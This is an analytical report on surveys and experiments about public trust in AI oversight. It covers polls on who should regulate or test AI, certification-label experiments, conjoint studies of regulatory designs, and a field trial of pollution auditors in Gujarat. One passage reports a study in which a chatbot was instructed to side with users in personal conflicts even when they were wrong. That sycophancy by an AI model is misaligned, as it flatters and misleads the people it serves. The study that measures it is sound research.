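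Melbourne Business School reports that 90% of Australians in the study were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country. Some of them were partly right, since Australia had no law specifically about AI, but the question also covered policies. In the same survey, 30% of Australians thought that current laws and safeguards were adequate to make AI use safe. At least two thirds of that group were unaware of any rules on AI, since at most 10% of respondents knew of any.

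Americans also judge government action they may know little about. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much, and only 1% weren't sure. Yet 59% of Navigator's respondents had heard little or nothing about a recent White House summit with technology companies, where President Trump argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. This also makes it doubtful that the summit explains the subsequent rise in AI's favourability.

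Even fewer people seem to know of the bodies that check AI. Minderoo Foundation's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that 9% of Australians had heard of their government's AI Safety Institute. The institute was new, and institutes in other countries may be better known. But in Navigator's poll, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who appears in the news far more often than any evaluator. It is unlikely that many more people have heard of METR or could explain what a notified body is.

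When large majorities support independent safety standards for AI companies, most supporters are probably judging the idea rather than any organisation's record. Their support is real and politically important, but we can't infer from it whether they would trust METR after learning who funds it, or TÜV SÜD after learning that manufacturers pay for its certificates.

### How much of an opinion comes from the question

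Removing an answer option from a survey question can change the apparent result. Most Australians in Minderoo's research, or at least the largest group, preferred a "balanced" approach to regulation. When they had to choose between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict ones. A campaigner could truthfully report only one of these results, but Minderoo, which campaigns for safer AI, to its credit published both.

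The format of a question also affects the answers. YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 American adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to select all that applied. Only 47% ticked "concerned", far below Quinnipiac's 73%. This is partly because Quinnipiac asked about human survival, but also because people can easily skip a box on a list, while everyone given a scale is asked how concerned they are.

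Surveys that ask whether people agree with a statement, as Ipsos does, are subject to *agreement bias*, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read. Suppose that 15% of respondents do this, while 44% really believe that AI has more benefits than drawbacks and 41% believe the opposite. Then 59% will agree that the benefits are greater, which matches the Ipsos figure. But if the pollster reverses the statement, 56% will agree that the drawbacks are greater. A small majority on an agree-or-disagree question is therefore unreliable without results from the reversed version. Comparisons between countries are even less reliable if people in some countries agree more readily than people in others.

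Some respondents also form a view only when someone asks for it. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and correlated their two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another, and 0 that their earlier answers didn't help predict the later ones. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.56 for how much people had heard about AI. Some people had surely learned something or changed their minds between interviews. But the share expecting a negative effect on the country hardly moved, from 42% to 39%, so many individual changes must have cancelled out.

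One remedy is to inform people before asking them. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) wrote a questionnaire that first describes worries about AI, such as systems becoming uncontrollable or criminals using AI to bring down energy grids, and then presents what other experts think. Answers given after a briefing should be better considered, but they depend on what the briefing includes, and most voters will never read one. They better indicate what people might think after a serious public debate than what people think now.

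## Surveys of whom the public trusts to oversee AI

People can want AI checked without trusting any particular checker. Surveys find very large majorities in favour of outside oversight, but respondents are divided or have no opinion when asked who should do it.

### Support for oversight in principle

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about possible rules for the most powerful AI systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported independent third-party review before deployment, 89% supported making companies publish safety test results, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Verasight paid for the survey itself. It sells surveys to companies and the media, so it gains more from publicity than from any particular policy.

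In the survey, 89% favoured third-party review and 11% opposed it, but the question had no option for people who were undecided. Other questions in the same survey let people say they weren't sure or didn't know enough, and between 33% and 56% did so. Support for third-party review would probably have been lower with that option, although supporters would still have far outnumbered opponents.

British results look similar. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes an Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 British adults. In it, 89% of respondents thought it important that AI is regulated independently, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Parker works for the institute, a research organisation that argues for stronger AI laws, and wrote the opinion piece in favour of such laws.

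It isn't clear what the respondents wanted regulation to be independent of. About half (51%) distrusted large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Some respondents may therefore not consider a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, independent.

Gallup asked Americans more directly who should test AI, in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which promotes American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 97% thought AI safety should be subject to rules. The table shows whom respondents wanted to write the rules and run the tests; they could choose more than one answer.

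| Job | Government | Companies together | Each company for itself | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rules | 54% | 53% | 16% | – |
| Testing AI systems before release | 48% | – | 37% | 72% |

Americans seem to think that different people should write the rules for AI and test the systems. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. SCSP might have hoped for more support for speed, so its interest is unlikely to explain this result.

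### Choosing an overseer

During a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, Verasight asked Americans which side they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) concludes that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic, but that describes only the 44% who chose a side.

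More people had a view on the general question of who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Of those surveyed, 49% chose the government, about 15% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure.

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). Many people probably want the government to have authority over AI because it is elected, but expect it to regulate AI badly.

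*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls to inform policymakers. Asked to choose, respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute presents the results as a mandate for binding standards. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight wordings the institute tried.

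AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions. Company-led standards meant that companies would judge whether they met their own standards, while government-led standards meant that the government would write the standards and judge whether companies met them. Neither option included an outside evaluator such as METR, so voters who wanted one had to choose the government, the companies or "not sure". The 62% therefore includes both people who trust the government and people who merely object to companies judging themselves.

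The research organisation RAND offered a much wider choice to 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. RAND then asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above".

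The most popular single answer was "none of the above". More than half of the people who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but someone who distrusted every organisation on the list would have given the same answer. Learning more about the candidates might help people without an opinion to choose, but it might not change the answers of people who distrust them all.

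RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. Sargent was also lead author of a RAND study of a possible multinational AI research organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and so has a professional interest in the idea. But the survey showed the options in random order and didn't favour the multinational one.

### Why Verasight and RAND seem to disagree

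Americans seem to prefer oversight by the government in Verasight's survey and by partnerships in RAND's. Differences in the options each survey offered could explain much of this apparent disagreement.

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 40 would most trust a partnership, 15 the government and 10 a private firm, while 35 have no view. A pollster then removes the partnership option. If 25 of its 40 supporters switch to the government, 5 switch to the firm and 10 give no opinion, the totals become 40 for the government, 15 for the firm and 45 with no opinion given. The government was far behind the partnership and now clearly leads the firm, although nobody has changed their mind.

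The AI Policy Institute's poll provides an example of this effect. 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no rules specific to AI, but only 38% wanted the ban when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The institute described the ban in identical words both times.

The two surveys also asked about different jobs. Verasight asked who should judge whether a model is safe, while RAND asked who should run the most capable systems. A public-private partnership that operated an AI system would be a first party, like Anthropic, and would still need someone else to check its work. RAND's result is therefore poor evidence about whom people would trust as an auditor.

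In two later polls that offered more options, neither a federal agency nor industry was a clear favourite. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports on an online survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026. To monitor AI safety, 23% chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), 18% an industry coalition and 13% an international board of industry experts, while 20% weren't sure. Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily AI users but compares it with figures for all Americans, so it probably applies to everyone surveyed.

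Just Capital sells companies a service that compares their public disclosures with what Americans expect, so it benefits if companies believe that disclosure earns trust. It also didn't recruit its respondents at random, so it gives no margin of error.

In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first with 48%. A new FDA-like agency got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% of people trusted none of the bodies listed. The agency may have done better than in Just Capital's survey only because people could choose more than one body. Navigator is a progressive polling group that advises on political messages, so it has some interest in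 finding support for regulation.

### Trust in governments around the world

Pew's international survey asked whether people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The Pew Charitable Trusts, Pew's main funder, has no obvious stake in which of these four the public trusts. The results below come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* and from *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). A median of 55% means trust was at or above 55% in about half of the 25 countries.

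| Regulator | Median share who trust it | Median share who don't | Americans who trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% | 32% | 44% |
| EU | 53% | 34% | 43% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Trust varied widely between countries around the median. In India, 89% of respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece. About seven in ten respondents in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU to do so, compared with about four in ten in Greece and Italy, although the same AI Act applies in all four countries.

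People's overall view of a government seems to explain much of this. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures for the United States were 57% and 12%. Few respondents could have been judging the EU's record of enforcing its rules on high-risk AI, because those rules did not yet apply.

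Surveys can also find very different levels of trust in the same country. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans in the Ipsos survey trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country Ipsos surveyed. At about the same time, Pew found that 44% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively. The difference in wording may have affected the answers, and online surveys such as Ipsos's may also reach different people. Comparing one country's Ipsos figure with another country's Pew figure would therefore be a mistake.

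### Party, country and AI use

Support for AI oversight differs little by party in the United States. In Verasight's survey, 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported third-party review. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred government-led standards.

Republicans and Democrats differ much more over whether to trust the government. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In June 2026, Republicans preferred the government to Anthropic by 38% to 9%, a larger margin than among Americans as a whole.

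Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Republicans used to be the more sceptical party. The most likely explanation for the change is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it. Poushter and colleagues found that supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most of the countries surveyed abroad. If this explanation is right, public trust in a government testing institute could rise or fall after an election even if its scientists and tests stayed the same.

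Trust in regulators beyond the national government can also vary with people's politics. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of everyone else.

Regular use of AI seems to affect whom people want to oversee it more than whether they want oversight. In Just Capital's survey, 29% of daily users wanted an industry coalition to monitor safety, compared with 18% of all Americans. Daily users were also slightly more likely to support pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully (78% versus 72%). Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, close to the national figure of 66%.

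People who are excited about AI tend to have more trust in almost every regulator. In Greece, 62% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In 15 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were mainly excited were also more likely to trust China to regulate AI. Someone who trusts every regulator may just be optimistic about AI.

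RAND tested several predictors at once in its survey, so each result holds the others constant. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. People more concerned about China leading in AI had higher odds of choosing the US government or private firms. People in households earning at least $100,000 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership as people in households earning under $25,000. These associations come from a single survey and don't show that wanting more monitoring causes people to trust multinational bodies.

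### Does the public trust independent auditors?

Campaigners for outside audits often claim that the public already trusts third parties more than governments or companies. Fathom's *AI Governance* makes this claim based on a survey in spring 2026. When Fathom asked Americans whom they trusted to ensure that AI has guardrails, 71% trusted independent experts, 61% technology companies, 51% federal agencies and 37% elected officials. Fathom is a nonprofit that takes no money from corporations, but it wants third-party experts to have a formal role in overseeing AI, and the survey supports its case.

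The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found a similar ranking. When asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, Americans most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. The institute campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI, so this result suits its purposes too.

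The percentages vary too much to be taken literally. Fathom found that 61% trusted technology companies, but in the Quinnipiac University Poll 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The finding that Americans prefer independent experts to AI companies is more reliable, because organisations with different interests have found it in their polls. The table shows questions from some of those polls.

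| Survey | Who would do the job | The job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | An independent third party | Reviewing powerful systems before deployment | 89% support |
| Gallup and SCSP | Independent experts | Running safety tests | 72% |
| Fathom | Independent experts | Ensuring guardrails | 71% |
| Navigator Research | Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | Regulating AI | 48%, with up to three choices |

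Only Verasight and Gallup asked about anything close to an audit, and both asked who should do the work rather than whom people trust. Navigator asked about regulating AI, which METR has no power to do. The word "experts" may also make people think of university scientists, whom they might trust more than an accounting firm or a consultancy.

None of these questions named an actual auditor, told people who would pay it, or described anything it had found. They also described the experts as independent, which gives people a reason to trust them but is the hardest thing to establish in practice. Another poll, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), used a similarly favorable word and found that 74% of American voters wanted a "bipartisan" government agency to regulate AI. People who like the sound of such an agency might not trust whatever agency Congress created.

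Auditors such as Schellman, whose clients pay it, and METR, which depends on developers for access, fit the description "independent experts" less neatly. Some people who support oversight by independent experts would surely accept these arrangements and others would not, but the surveys can't show how many.

A Verasight survey suggests how much a name can affect support for a proposal. Verasight asked people about a plan to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and told a randomly chosen group that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it was 59% without his name and 48% with it. An unfamiliar auditor would provoke weaker feelings than a famous senator, but telling people that the company being audited had paid for the audit could easily have a larger effect.

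A pollster could test what affects trust in a safety review by describing the same favourable review to everyone and randomly varying who paid the reviewer, what the reviewer could examine, and whether the company could edit the report. A seven-country conjoint experiment comes closer to this than any of the polls. It had people choose between regulatory designs whose features varied at random.

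## Experiments on labels, certificates and regulatory designs

Telling people that someone has checked an AI system sometimes makes them trust it more, but the size of the effect varies between experiments. Most of these experiments test a *certification label*, a mark or seal showing that a system has a certificate. Researchers show the label to some participants and not to others, or to everyone halfway through, and compare the answers. Unlike an opinion poll, this can show that a label changed people's minds. Few researchers have tried to show that people were right to change their minds, which is much harder.

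### Labels that raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a real label, which the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, designed for digital services that pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The study surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again as if each had received it.

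With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. People still trusted labeled AI less for decisions like a diagnosis than unlabeled AI for tasks like choosing music.

Everyone in the study saw the label, so there was no comparison group. Participants rated a system, read about a trust label and then rated the same system again, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A second group that read something unrelated between the two ratings would have shown how much of the 9-point rise came from the label.

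de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by showing the label to only some participants. In the first of their three experiments, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. On seven-point scales, a simple label raised *cognitive trust* (the belief that the system is competent) by 0.95 points and *affective trust* (the feeling that it is well-meaning and honest) by 0.84. It raised people's intention to use such systems by 1.10 points. In the second experiment, with 232 people, the simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points, and a version that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.63.

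Effects this large and variable are hard to accept as accurate. The first two experiments used the same simple label, scenario and recruitment method, yet the label's effect on cognitive trust more than doubled in the second. The third experiment is more reliable because it had 846 participants, recruited to resemble the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. In that experiment, the detailed label raised cognitive trust by 0.79 points, less than a third of its effect in the second.

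The third experiment also tested how one system's label affects trust in another. After rating a labelled system, participants rated a second one that was explicitly described as having no label. Their cognitive trust in the second system averaged 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label on either system. Their intention to use it was also 0.29 points lower, but affective trust showed no clear difference.

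A developer could lose customers because a competitor obtained a certificate, even if its own product stayed the same. This would be fair if certification were cheap and open to everyone, since the lack of a certificate would then be a bad sign. But when few bodies can issue certificates, an uncertified developer may just be waiting to be assessed.

Participants in the third experiment read that a panel of experts had verified that the labelled system met the criteria for trustworthy AI, and they had no particular reason to doubt this. The experiment therefore partly measured whether people believed what the researchers told them. De Almeida and colleagues also didn't check whether participants had noticed or understood the label.

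### Labels that made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in AI systems. But participants trusted a system more if they trusted the institution that issued its seal.

This is encouraging, because a seal should be only as persuasive as the certifier behind it. However, people who trust a certifier may be more trusting in general, like the AI enthusiasts in Pew's international survey who trusted almost every regulator. A researcher could separate the two explanations by randomly giving participants good or bad information about the certifier.

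*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people from a German online panel to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers. The first was an AI system presented with no information about checks. The second was an AI system with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars. The third was an AI system that had been *formally verified*, meaning that a mathematical proof guaranteed some aspect of its behaviour for every possible input, such as never recommending a risky portfolio to a cautious client. The fourth was a certified human.

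A proof is much stronger evidence than a test, which covers only the cases someone thought to try, but participants didn't trust the verified AI more than the others. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.16 for the unchecked AI, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants did feel that they understood the verified AI better than the unchecked one (3.30 against 2.95), although the materials didn't explain verification at length.

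People entrusted an average of €51,673 to the unchecked AI, €54,454 to the certified one and €56,020 to the verified one. The median was €65,000 for the verified AI and €50,000 for the other two. Tausch and colleagues suggest that quality checks might affect people's behaviour without their being aware. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The averages for the verified and unchecked AI differ by about €4,300, which is small given how widely the investments varied. Many people also chose round numbers, so the median could have changed a lot if a few people had chosen differently.

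Investment results had a much larger effect. The researchers told half of the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year for five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, citing market conditions as part of the reason. People rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.42. Returns are much easier to understand than a proof, but they are a poor way to judge an adviser, since a good one can lose money in a bad market.

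The participants had no real money at stake, which may have made them careless about the adviser's quality. But this can't fully explain why the certificate failed, because they reacted strongly to the profits and losses, which were also imaginary.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the three studies' results for trust. The last column shows each change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's ratings varied, so that results from different scales are roughly comparable.

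| Study | Comparison | Trust without label | Trust with label | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | Same 302 people, before and after | 49.4 out of 100 | 58.5 | +0.30 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | Same 302 people, before and after | 66.7 out of 100 | 73.3 | +0.27 |
| Tausch and colleagues, certified AI | 129 people and 130 others | 3.16 out of 5 | 3.06 | −0.12 |
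| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 people in two groups | 4.27 out of 7 | 5.06 | +0.66 |

Before-and-after studies can make a modest effect look larger. Scharowski and colleagues describe their high-stakes result as a medium-sized effect (0.51) because they compare the average rise with how much individual changes varied. The rise is only 0.30 when compared with how much people differed from one another, which is the usual measure when different groups see different things.

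The experiment with financial advisers was large enough that it would probably have detected an effect of this size, so a small sample is not a good explanation for its result. Its figures are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.36 standard deviations to a rise of 0.13.

The difference in wording may be a better explanation. Participants in the MyJob experiments read that certified systems met the criteria for trustworthy AI. Those who saw the TÜV certificate read that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, because it covered only the adviser's standards and processes. If this caveat made the difference, stating a certificate's limits makes it much less persuasive. An experiment could test this by showing the same label with and without the caveat.

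Familiarity with the issuer doesn't explain the pattern well. TÜV is well known in Germany, yet its certificate had no clear effect, while a label from an unnamed foundation raised trust considerably in Britain. Germans may trust TÜV to inspect cars but have no view on whether it can inspect an AI system.

The evidence that labels matter more when the stakes are high is also weaker than it first looks. In the Swiss survey, trust rose by 9 points for high-stakes uses and 7 for low-stakes ones, but answers varied more for the high-stakes uses, so the two increases are almost equal in standard deviations. De Almeida and colleagues randomly assigned participants to high-stakes systems, which evaluated job or degree applications, or low-stakes ones, which recommended music or television series. The label worked about equally well in both. However, people want labels more when the stakes are high.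 In the Swiss survey, 63% preferred to have the label on their high-stakes system and 22% on their low-stakes one.

Another possible explanation is that people already trusted the online bank, so a label could add little. Tausch and colleagues describe research suggesting that a seal raises trust in a doubtful website but adds little once people think the site is trustworthy. However, average trust in the bank's unchecked AI was only slightly above the middle of the scale.

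Magdalena Wischnewski of TU Dortmund worked on both studies that found little or no effect. That is no reason to doubt either study, but the same result from two unrelated teams would be stronger evidence.

### Does trust follow accuracy?

None of these four studies shows that labels produce calibrated trust. How much people should trust a seal depends on how strict the certifier is, which the participants had no way to know. To test calibration, a study would have to vary how well the labelled systems work or, better still, how often the label is right.

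OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Some had a certified system and others an uncertified one, and either kind could be reliable or unreliable. Before using it, people trusted the certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. OwnYourAI sells AI consulting, including help with certification, so it has some interest in the subject.

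After people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust, which depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust. But the certificate also made people more likely to follow an unreliable system's advice when the advice was correct.

People can apparently correct misplaced trust in a certificate once they see how a system performs. But this is least likely with the systems where certificates are most needed, such as hiring tools and AI that reads medical scans, because users rarely see the mistakes.

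The closest test of calibration is a simulated market in Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as judging whether a hotel review was fake. In each round they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were bad. They showed some participants no information about the systems, others each system's accuracy score, and others both that score and a score for the quality of the system's data.

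A bad system could have a good accuracy score, so relying on that score alone was like relying on a certifier that sometimes passes bad systems. Adding the data score removed the uncertainty, but the researchers tested this only in the market with the most bad systems.

Without scores, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only a little from experience. The accuracy score helped them avoid bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of those systems. People chose better systems but didn't delegate more often, which is much closer to calibrated trust than a general rise in confidence would be.

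But people used the accuracy score less well as bad systems became more common, which is when a good score most needs checking. Even those who saw both scores were too cautious. They avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything.

The scores in this market were always true, though sometimes incomplete, and no certifier earned fees or had a reputation to protect. Erlei and colleagues therefore show that people can use an imperfect label sensibly, but they do not show that people could recognise a lenient auditor.

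A label can also change trust in the right direction without changing much else. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some people saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the banner's wording and the kind of trust.

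Yet the warning had no detectable effect on how sure people were that they had behaved well, though the results don't rule out a small effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. It also had no detectable effect on whether they intended to put things right. People may respond differently to a certificate, which is good news, than to a warning. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about label studies that measure only what people say about their trust.

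### Whom people want as certifiers

Interviewees fairly consistently wanted independent bodies to issue labels. The 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they certify, and one suggested a non-governmental organisation. OwnYourAI summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 ordinary users, and both groups preferred independent certifiers. In Britain, participants in Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance* wanted the issuer to be independent and expert.

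For most of the British participants, though, knowing that a product was certified was enough to build trust. People may want a certifier to be independent but never check whether it is. They could then trust a certifier that takes money from its clients as much as one that doesn't.

AI practitioners were more divided. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers and engineers, about labels modelled on the EU's energy ratings for appliances. The issuer's credibility was one of the main influences on their trust, but some preferred third-party certification and others were content for companies to certify themselves. Five had worked with at least one of the researchers, and all had volunteered, so they may not be typical of the industry.

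People can also misread what a certificate covers. Of the 12 Swiss interviewees, 11 found that the label's criteria for "security" roughly matched what they had expected, but only two found the same for "fair user interaction". Some also pointed out that the label didn't cover an AI system's accuracy, and worried that it could encourage blind trust.

*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) studied which kinds of certificate appealed to 203 German participants. For low-risk uses, certificates for a company's whole AI management system seemed to work best. This result favours firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, but is less helpful to users who want to know whether a particular product works.

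### Choosing between regulatory designs

Kahdan, Stead and Salge used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. For example, someone might choose between a safety-first policy run by the government and an innovation-first policy run by technology companies. The researcher can't tell from one such choice whether the person cared about safety or about the government. But the features are assigned at random, so across thousands of choices, safety-first policies appear equally often with each kind of regulator. If people choose them more often overall, the emphasis on safety must be why.

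Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about the benefits and risks of using AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then compared pairs of proposals for regulating each use. Each proposal prioritized safety or innovation, gave control to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

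Safety had by far the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). They also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. The table shows how the countries differed.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or companies | International or national |
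|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

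China's result for safety was in the same direction as the others but too weak to rule out chance. The two countries with the most advanced AI industries were the only ones that didn't favour international control, perhaps because they have the most to lose by sharing it. People had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI at work, but they preferred governments for policing and warfare. They favoured international rules most strongly for warfare.

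People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety, while being on the political left or right made no difference. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared somewhat less about safety and more about having governments in charge.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that current policies differ from what citizens want, and that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and market-led rules, differs most. This is convincing for safety but less so for who should be in charge, because the average gap there is only 3 points. Such a small gap could mean that most people hardly care whether governments or companies do the regulating, or that two large groups hold strong and opposite views that nearly cancel out.

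The small gap also doesn't show that people are indifferent to who checks AI systems, because the proposals in this experiment offered only governments and technology companies. Independent experts were popular in opinion polls that included them.

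## Field evidence from auditing in other industries

AI auditing is too new to have a measured track record, but in some older industries researchers have checked whether auditors' reports were accurate. The best of these studies is about factory pollution in western India.

### The Gujarat pollution trial

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably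 not taking all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of an alternative, run with the board's help. Over two years, 233 randomly chosen plants used the new system while 240 others kept the old one. The researchers assigned each plant in the new system an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy, so the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

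The engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, which showed how auditors normally behaved. For particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of their readings just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. The auditors were making numbers up, because if plants had been holding their emissions just below the limit, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too.

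Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The table covers all pollutants. Its last two rows are rough calculations from the trial's figures, made on the assumption that auditors never reported a reading as above the limit when it was within it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
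| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a passed reading was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, a pass from an auditor gave the board very little information. Without any information about a plant, the board should have put the chance that a reading was within the limit at 56%, and a pass should have raised that only to 66%.

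Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. So the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from recruiting more honest auditors.

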